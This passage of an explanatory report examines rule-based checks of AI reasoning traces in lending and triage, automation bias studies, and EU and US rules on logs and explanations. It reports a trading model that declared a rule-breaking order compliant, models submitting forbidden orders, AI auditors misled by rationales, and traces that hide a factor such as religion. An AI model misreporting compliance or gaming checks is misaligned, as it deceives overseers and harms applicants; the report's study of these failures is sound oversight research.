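The most direct remedy is to use the check only for measurement, not for training. Rewarding or penalizing traces during training can also make them less informative about how the model reached its answers. However, avoiding this training means giving up the gains that well-designed step scores can bring. A lender that buys its model may not know what the developer trained it on. If the lender tries ten models and picks the one with the highest pass rate, it is also selecting for passing, even without doing any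 training itself.

Logging every attempt takes little effort and directly addresses retrying. The log should keep each trace, its inputs, the verdict and the version of the prompt. In the example with 1,000 applications, it would show the 65 failures on the first attempt instead of only the one that remained after the third. A simple rule could then send a case to a loan officer whenever an input changed between attempts without a new document to support it, as when €23,000 of liabilities became €10,000. Somebody has to look at the log, though. The bank that Berg and colleagues studied recorded every attempt, but its risk managers had rarely used the record.

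## Whether a passed check reassures people wrongly

Suppose a lender's model gets 50 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong, and a check flags 20% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. The check flags 10 of the wrong decisions and passes 40. It also flags about 48 of the 950 right decisions and passes about 902. So 40 of the 942 decisions that pass are wrong, an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 5% before the check.

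A loan officer who sees "passed" on the screen may have much more confidence in the decision than the check justifies. To tell whether a pass falsely reassures people in this way, we need to know both how much confidence it justifies and how people react to it.

### The arithmetic of a pass

If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that a passed decision is wrong is:

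*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of all decisions that are wrong and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. In the example this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.9025), so 4.2% of the decisions that pass are wrong. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and varies the other inputs.

| Catch rate | Errors among passes if 5% of decisions are wrong | Errors among passes if 20% are wrong |
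|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*), which is 0.84 in the example. If a check flags right and wrong decisions equally often, the multiplier is 1 and a pass provides no evidence about whether the decision is right.

A failed check can still be informative when a passed one isn't. Of the 58 decisions that the check flags, 10 (about 17%) are wrong, so the officer has good reason to look at the flagged decisions. A pass also indicated little in the audit for skipped rules that Leng and colleagues ran on medical scores. About 57% of all the answers were wrong, compared with 53% of those that passed.

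The catch rate in the formula has to be the share of wrong decisions that the program catches. A program might catch 95% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of wrong decisions.

Even a weak check lowers the error rate a little, as long as people stay equally careful. Suppose the loan officer would find 40% of the 50 wrong decisions without the check, leaving 30. With the check, the officer corrects the 10 flagged ones and reads the rest. If the officer still finds 40% of the 40 that passed, 24 errors remain. If the officer skims decisions because they passed, and finds only 25% of the 40, 30 errors remain, as many as without the check. If the officer finds less than 25%, more errors remain than without the check.

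False reassurance is mainly a danger with weak checks. A check that catches 80% of wrong decisions doesn't carry this risk. It lets through only 10 of them, so even an officer who reviewed none of the passed cases would leave fewer errors than before.

### A trader's reasons and four auditors

Written reasons can also make a reviewer less careful. Luo and colleagues tested this on AI auditors in the simulated market described earlier. A trading model starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. It writes its reasons and a compliance statement with each order. A fixed program, the engine, keeps the accounts and rejects any order that breaks a rule, regardless of what the model wrote.

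DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as a trader told to take calculated risks, noted a 15.4% price rise against a 10% limit but still called its order compliant. There was a second reason for the engine to reject the order, because 100 of the 900 shares were too new to resell. The prompt did not include when the model bought those shares, so only the price error was clearly a failure to apply information the model had.

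Newer models also submit forbidden orders. On average across sessions, the engine rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra's figure is low partly because it acted cautiously, placing no orders in about 42% of its sessions.

The researchers then took 256 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's orders, half of which the engine had rejected, and asked four models to act as auditors and decide whether each order should go through. The auditors always saw the rules, the account and the order. In some versions they also saw the trader's rationale, alone, with an instruction to check specific items, or with the engine's verdict. The table shows the share of rejected orders that each auditor wrongly accepted.

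| Auditor | No rationale | Rationale | Rationale and instruction to check | Rationale and engine's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.25% | 14.84% | 1.56% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders without the rationale, 19 with it, and 2 when it also had the instruction. It never rejected a good order in any version, so the instruction didn't simply make it stricter. For the other three auditors, the differences between versions could be due to chance. In an earlier run on 64 of the same orders, a DeepSeek auditor's false acceptances rose from 25.0% to 46.9% with the rationale, so Claude Fable isn't the only model that a rationale can mislead.

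In 18 of Claude Fable's 19 mistakes, the trader lacked the cash or shares for the order. No auditor accepted an order that broke the price limit, so none was misled by a claim like the one about the 15.4% rise. A fixed program can compare an order's cost with the available cash using very little computation, and the engine determined the correct answers this way.

The wording of the instruction may matter. All the prompts told the auditor not to treat the trader's rationale as authoritative, but for Claude Fable that general warning was much less effective than a list of things to check, such as cash, holdings and price limits. A lender could likewise ask its reviewers to compare the stated income with the payslip instead of just telling them to be sceptical.

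The engine's verdict helped all four auditors, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted 14.2% of the bad orders when shown the engine's rejection. Because the verdicts in this test were always right, the test can't show whether an auditor would also follow a mistaken pass. The auditors were models rather than people.

In the same study, Luo and colleagues compared ways to detect market manipulation. They generated 900 trades, half of them part of a suspicious pattern, such as one account buying and selling similar amounts within a short time. Fixed rules reached an F1 score of 70.0%, and the four language models scored between 60.6% and 70.9%. A simple statistical classifier reached 89.2%, but it had trained on 900 labelled examples of the same patterns, while the language models had none. The methods read trade records rather than reasoning, so the results give little indication of how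 well they would check a trace.

Like the medical scorers, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable had similar overall scores but made different errors. Kimi K3 missed about 8% of the manipulative trades and Claude Fable missed about 25%, but Kimi K3 raised many more false alarms.

### Wrong advice to clinicians

Research on people started with simpler AI tools. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy.

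People can defer heavily to advice that comes with no reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The suggestions were right for the first 10, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A check that passes ten sound loans in a row could build the same kind of trust. According to the review, none of the studies it found directly tested whether fluent language makes the problem worse.

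*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

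The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the help the other group received on those three cases, rather than from the errors lowering physicians' performance below its usual level. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) did compare clinicians with and without AI. They chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% with inaccurate AI.

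These experiments use far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 they had also been wrong without it. In the other 12, about one in 440 of all assisted readings, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Measuring harm by how often pathologists agreed with wrong advice would therefore greatly overstate it.

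### What an explanation adds

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice only by giving people the same advice with and without the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this with AI advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations made people more willing to agree, raising the share of correct advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But explanations did not make people better at spotting errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

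iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result from the screening of entries to a social impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding a written explanation made evaluators follow the advice more often but didn't improve the outcome.

Explaining a recommendation sometimes has little effect on how closely people follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then gave them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference to that figure.

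The best evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, some without AI and others with GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which had little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear improvement.

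When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed its top diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the ranked list, 30.6% with the standard answer and 30.4% with the reasoning steps. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but they hardly helped compared with the standard answer, which gave almost no explanation.

Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its steps, with 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

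Readers can also spot a bad answer when the reasoning is visibly faulty. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes 50 cases in which physicians rejected a model's reasoning as circular or invented. In 49 of those cases, they then declined to rank the model's final answer first. But reasoning that has passed a rule-based check should contain fewer obvious faults, so the errors that remain may give readers less warning.

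This fits Fok and Weld's argument, which *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises, that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together because they don't help the person verify the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. A loan officer can verify an income figure if the trace points to the payslip, but a long argument that the income is stable may just be persuasive.

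### Lending decisions

Bank staff don't reliably notice when AI advice is unfair. In an experiment that EU Policy Lab (2025) describes, banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

An explanation can help if it reveals the problem. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. A model's written reasoning often wouldn't reveal such a penalty, as the earlier experiments on undisclosed influences found.

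Encouraging people to question the AI may work better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when a researcher encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Since the physicians in Pakistan had also learned to evaluate AI output critically, general training may not be enough. A prompt at the moment of decision could have more effect, but these studies differ too much to establish that.

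### When the evidence seems to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a passed check. The researchers built CORA, an AI tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, marked whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

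A supporting citation works somewhat like a passed check. In this study, three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% when they didn't. These figures imply that treating a lack of support as a warning would catch about 54% of CORA's wrong answers and wrongly flag about 15% of its right ones. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time overall, but 7.1% of the time when its answer appeared to be supported.

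The physicians' behaviour changed much more. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%) when no citation seemed to support CORA, and in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when one did. Physicians who started with a wrong answer also adopted CORA's correct one more often when a citation seemed to support it (76.9%, compared with 34% when none did).

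The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations seemed supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its citations generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians also judged the support themselves, whereas a loan officer would get a pass from software. That could make the pass less persuasive, or more persuasive if the officer assumes the software checked everything.

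### The effect of a "checked" label

The effect of a "checked" label on a loan officer or clinician remains untested, and none of these experiments isolates it. The evidence on explanations doesn't show what that effect would be, because a label adds the claim that someone or something has verified the reasoning.

Two studies of other tasks address a similar question. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 people an automatic fact-checker that marked claims in articles as verified or misleading. Of 29 verdicts on misleading claims, the tool got 12 right and the participants got 15 right. Most of the rest were marked as verified. The participants didn't just copy the tool, but the figures don't show how they would have done without its verdicts.

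Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university course that gave students AI-written study materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named tutor had checked all the materials and corrected the drafts. In interviews and feedback, 36 students seemed to take the label as a reason to use the materials but not as a reason to stop checking them. That is encouraging, but students may misreport how carefully they check. Every student who received the materials also saw the label, so the study can't separate the label's effect from that of the tutor's corrections.

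A lender could test the effect of a label by giving loan officers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations with the same written reasoning, and randomly adding "passed" to half of each kind. It would measure how much the label lowers the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch, and compare that fall with the break-even point in the earlier example, where a drop from 40% to 25% cancelled the check's benefit.

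The test should include several types of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a study by the UK's financial regulator of explanations for AI credit decisions, distinguishes between using wrong input data, relying too much on one factor, and ignoring a relevant one. A label might do little harm when the input is visibly wrong but make officers much less likely to notice a missing factor.

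### Displays that state what was not checked

A screen could show what was and wasn't checked, instead of a single "passed". For a loan, it could show that the arithmetic and the debt-to-income limit passed, but that nobody has checked for debts outside the file. For a patient, it could show that the vital signs match the monitor, but that the program didn't assess the "not high-risk" judgement. This would be more accurate, but it may not improve people's decisions.

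*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* offers the nearest evidence. When the AI withheld its doubtful predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment 55% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw every prediction and 62% when they worked alone. Withholding predictions also led to more missed cases (false negatives). Clinicians may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, when a program hasn't assessed something, the display should say "not checked" rather than leave a blank.

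A display also needs a category for things a program can't settle. The fact-checker in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* always labelled the one unverifiable claim either "verified" or "misleading", while participants recognised it as unverifiable in 3 of 5 cases.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how uncertain a language model was. With one score for the whole answer, people looked for outside evidence more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, which is what a good display should achieve. With a more detailed display of how the answer's statements related to each other, some participants felt less need to verify anything. A long list of passed checks could similarly make a loan officer feel less need to verify the reasoning.

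What people see next to the answer also affects how well they check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used the full text, selected passages or an AI-written explanation to check data that an AI had extracted from documents. The explanations made checking quick but led people to rely on the AI too much and miss errors. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a program chose which AI-written analyses to show. It tended to choose evidence against the AI's recommendation when the recommendation was wrong, and people relied on the AI more appropriately as a result. A lender could apply both findings by showing the relevant line of the payslip, along with any fact in the file that counts against the decision.

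A warning may have little effect if the advice is persuasive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked online participants to choose between two funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. The study did not test bank staff, but its result is a reason not to rely on a small-print warning under the word "passed".

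Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that make people check explicitly before they revise an answer. For a loan, the officer could confirm the income against the payslip before the screen shows that the trace passed. In important cases, the officer could record a decision before seeing the model's answer, as in a blind re-decision.

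## Whether such records meet European traceability rules

Storing a trace marked "passed" for every loan helps a lender meet some duties under European law but does very little for others. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, output that staff can interpret, competent human oversight, and explanations for people who believe a decision has harmed them. None of these duties mentions a model's reasoning text. The strictest requirement to give a true account comes from data protection law, which already applies. Most of the AI Act's duties for lending and triage start on 2 December 2027.

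### Which systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5 includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that triage emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, gives the full wording. The credit entry covers only "natural persons", so it excludes models that assess companies, like the one at Erste Bank. The entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

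A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. An agent that only collects missing payslips might qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using their data to evaluate their finances. A model that recommends approving or refusing a personal loan is therefore very unlikely to qualify.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys its model is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

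### Logs of events

Article 12 is the Act's main rule on traceability. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, not for lending or hospital systems.

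*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests logging each run of the model and its details, the versions of the data, and an identifier for the process that produced the model. An engineer could then find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and notice when the system's behaviour drifts, without a record of the model's reasons.

The verdict of a rule-based check fits Article 12 better than the trace does, because Article 12 is about recording events and a verdict is an event. Suppose 2% of traces fail the check against source records in March, and 9% fail in April after the provider updates the model. The lender could find this new risk from the log without reading any traces. This works only if the log includes the failed attempts that the system retried.

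Articles 19 and 26 set how long providers and deployers, respectively, must keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives a minimum of six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and limits the duty to logs under the deployer's control. A lender whose supplier releases only a summary of the model's reasoning therefore has no duty under Article 26 to keep the rest. Banks that must already keep records under financial services law must keep the logs with those records.

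Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. If a hospital triages a patient in January and deletes the log in July, it can't reconstruct the decision when the patient complains in September. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

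### Output that staff can interpret and override

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It protects the loan officer or nurse using the system, but gives the applicant or patient no right to an explanation. A trace can help deployers interpret the output. For example, an officer who reads "1,500 / 4,000 = 37.5%" can see that the new loan's payment is missing from the sum, but could not tell this from "approve" alone.

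The same article requires instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations. A provider that supplies written reasoning should therefore warn that the reasoning may omit a factor that influenced the decision, as happened in the experiments on loans and triage. Without that warning, an officer could easily misread the output.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

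A checked trace could help an officer meet this duty by saving them from redoing the sums, but a "passed" label may also make them less careful. The Act mentions this danger, called automation bias, but sets no test for it, such as how many planted errors an officer must catch. A lender could therefore train its staff on automation bias without knowing whether they resist it.

The evidence of oversight that IAPP recommends mostly concerns people: a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisational chart isn't enough to show oversight. A trace supplies none of the recommended evidence, though a failed check is a good trigger for intervention.

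### Explanations for the person affected

Article 86 is the only one of these duties that gives the applicant or patient an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

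The lender needs different records to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Its logs can establish the AI's role by showing that the model recommended refusal and a loan officer confirmed it 18 minutes later. The main elements are reasons, so the model's trace is at least relevant. But the article requires the reasons for the final decision, which may differ from the model's. If the officer refused because of something the borrower said on the phone, the trace gives the wrong reasons, even if it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

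The right covers decisions a person makes with AI advice, which is its main advantage over data protection law. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and emergency triage, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A triage tool may belong to both groups, and the amended text doesn't make clear which date applies, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier one.

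The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26, as well as the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and keeps its original start date of 2 August 2026. The regulation doesn't settle whether a refused borrower can use that right before the postponed articles apply, because the lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

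If a system was on the market before its start date, the Act also exempts its provider and deployers until the system's design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption includes Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for systems built on language models, because replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but the regulation doesn't address that case.

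According to the regulation, one reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, describes the harmonised standards and the European Commission's guidelines as still in development. Until they appear, lenders have to decide for themselves which events to log and how to show that their oversight works.

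### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice explained what that information has to contain.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after she failed an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, however, that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or a sufficient reason for withholding it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

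According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Vienna court wanted CK to receive at least the personal data behind each factor in her score, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The Court of Justice instead required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must show her which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An explanation is inadequate if people can't use it to challenge the decision, because that is its purpose.

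The agency had also relied on trade secrets, but the court rejected a blanket exemption for them. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A lender therefore can't settle a request for information just by replying that its supplier keeps the model's workings confidential.

This right depends on how automated the decision is. The GDPR rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the Court of Justice read that broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply to a lender whose loan officer confirms every recommendation. A 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers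 ask for an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data.

### What "actually applied" means for an unfaithful trace

The judgment was about a credit score, so applying it to a language model's prose takes some interpretation. On a narrow reading, the lender only has to describe which data went to the model, which policy the model had to follow, and what happened to its answer. On a broader reading, the lender also has to disclose any personal data that changed the result. The broader reading seems to fit the judgment better, since the court wanted people to understand how a company used their data and suggested telling them how different data would have changed the result.

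If that is right, a lender can't just send the applicant a trace that passed. In the earlier case of a refusal at 40%, the trace passed even though a sentence about religion tipped the decision, so it would misinform her about which data mattered. The lender would be describing a procedure that could have justified the refusal rather than the one it used.

Even a faithful trace may be the wrong document to send. A model can write several pages about one application, which is close to the step-by-step description that the court thought inadequate. Someone would have to shorten the trace, and each cut could remove something that mattered to the decision.

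The court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result points to a better method, because a lender can test the explanation. Suppose an applicant earns €4,000 a month and her debt payments, including the new loan, total €1,600, or 40% of her income. The lender reruns the unchanged file 100 times and gets 90 refusals. It then lowers the payments to €1,400, or 35%, and gets 8 refusals in 100 runs. The lender can truthfully tell her that lower debt payments would probably have changed the result. Like the earlier test that removed the sentence about religion, this one works whether or not the trace is faithful.

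### Tools that map records to the Act

Some toolmakers think much of the evidence for these duties can come directly from software as it runs. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records what an AI system does and labels each record with the relevant article of the Act. The paper's example is an AI assistant for loan approvals.

The lender first registers the assistant as high-risk. When a request arrives, one filter blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another replaces personal details such as email addresses. The platform then logs the model's identity, the time it took and the amount of text it processed. It also stores hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that reveal any later change to either. A reviewer approves or rejects the result, and the platform records who did so. Finally, the platform exports everything as one file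 with its own hash.

Traccia maps its records to Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, and to rules on disclosing the use of AI and reporting incidents, but not to Article 13 or Article 86. That limit is sensible, and Naik and colleagues also place legal conformity itself outside the tool's scope. They say an audit needs the model's chain of thought because the reasoning behind an action is otherwise lost. Article 12 doesn't require keeping the chain of thought, and the stored text preserves the model's reasoning only if it reflects that reasoning faithfully.

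An auditor could mistake the hashes for evidence that an explanation is true. Naik and colleagues write that the hashes guarantee a "faithful representation" of the original interaction. This means that nobody has altered the record, which is valuable, but hashing works the same way whether the recorded explanation is true or false.

The platform deletes raw records on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, so a lender has to check that its plan keeps them for at least six months. The platform also removes sensitive details from stored records. If the model used any of those details, the lender needs another copy of them to tell an applicant which of her data affected the decision.

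*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) measures explanations instead of events. It uses SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Despite its name, the framework does not involve reasoning traces. Each explanation's quality score is weighted 50% on how much of the prediction it accounts for, 30% on agreement between the two methods, and 20% on stability over time. The main measure is the share of decisions with no explanation scoring above a set threshold.

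In a case study of a fraud detection system, the share of poorly explained decisions rose from 11% to 23% in a year while accuracy stayed stable, so a lender that watched only accuracy would have missed the change. But some of the figures are inconsistent. Pathak attributes 78% of the poorly explained decisions to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume. Even if every decision on those transactions had been poorly explained, they would account for only about half of the poorly explained share (12 of the 23 percentage points).

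Pathak's legal mapping also has problems. Article 13 now starts in December 2027 at the earliest, not on 2 August 2026 as Pathak writes. Explanations for affected people come under Article 86, although Pathak writes that Article 13 requires systems to explain individual decisions on demand. The case study fits the Act poorly because the credit entry in Annex III excludes fraud detection. Tracking explanation quality could still help a lender, particularly one with a conventional scoring model. Pathak leaves language models for later work.

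Consumer advocates and legal scholars judge an explanation by what the affected person can do with it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Neither a file of hashes and model versions nor a high score for agreement between SHAP and LIME does that. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes Article 86 but argues that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

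The toolmakers have the better case on Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, which require records of events, because software records events more reliably than people do. The critics are more persuasive on Article 86 and the GDPR, because an explanation has to be both true and usable by a person without technical training, and none of these tools tests for both.

### One refused loan

Suppose the applicant with the 40% ratio applies for a personal loan in January 2028, and the bank's AI system is new enough for the Act to apply. As before, the policy sets a limit of 43% but also permits refusal at 40%. The model recommends refusal because 40% "leaves little room for unexpected costs". The trace passes every check, and a loan officer confirms the refusal.

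| Duty | What the bank needs | What the passed trace contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | A record of events, such as the input, model version, output and officer's decision | The check's verdict is a useful event; the text is optional |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | The logs for at least six months, with its other financial records | Nothing |
| Interpretable output (Article 13) | Output the officer can understand, and instructions that state the system's limits | The ratio and the stated concern |
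| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A trained officer with the authority to disagree | Correct sums, but perhaps a less careful officer |
| Notice (Article 26) | To tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk AI system on her application | Nothing |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Possible elements, which the bank must verify |
| Data protection (GDPR) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | A starting point for tests |

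When she asks for an explanation, the bank first has to work out which right applies, and its logs can help. If the officer confirmed all of the last 1,000 recommendations, usually within a minute, the bank will struggle to argue that a person really decided, and the GDPR right probably applies. If the officer often disagreed and wrote down why, Article 86 becomes more important, and the bank has to give the officer's reasons as well as the model's role.

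Next, the bank has to test the stated reason by rerunning the file with lower debts and without the sentence about religion. If only the debts matter, it can send the applicant a short letter with the ratio, the other facts that counted, and the level of debt at which the model would probably have recommended approval. If religion matters, the bank has to reconsider the refusal, because the GDPR tightly restricts automated decisions based on religious belief and the decision may also be unlawful discrimination. It should then look for other applicants affected in the same way.

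If her ratio had been 45% and the policy allowed no exceptions, the passed trace would be far more useful, because the bank could show her the income, the debts and the limit, and she could check the division herself. The bank would still need the logs and have to tell her that it used AI.

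## Whether such records meet North American rules

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A trace that passed every check can help the lender write this notice, but the reasons in the trace may not be the real ones. Separate rules cover banks' models and clinical software, and a Canadian guideline on model risk takes effect in 2027.

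### The reasons in a refusal notice

An adverse action notice must state the principal reasons for the decision. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the Regulation B rule that citing the lender's internal policies or a failing credit score is not enough. So a lender can't just write "does not meet our lending standards", however good its records are.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see its relevance. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that listing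 more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

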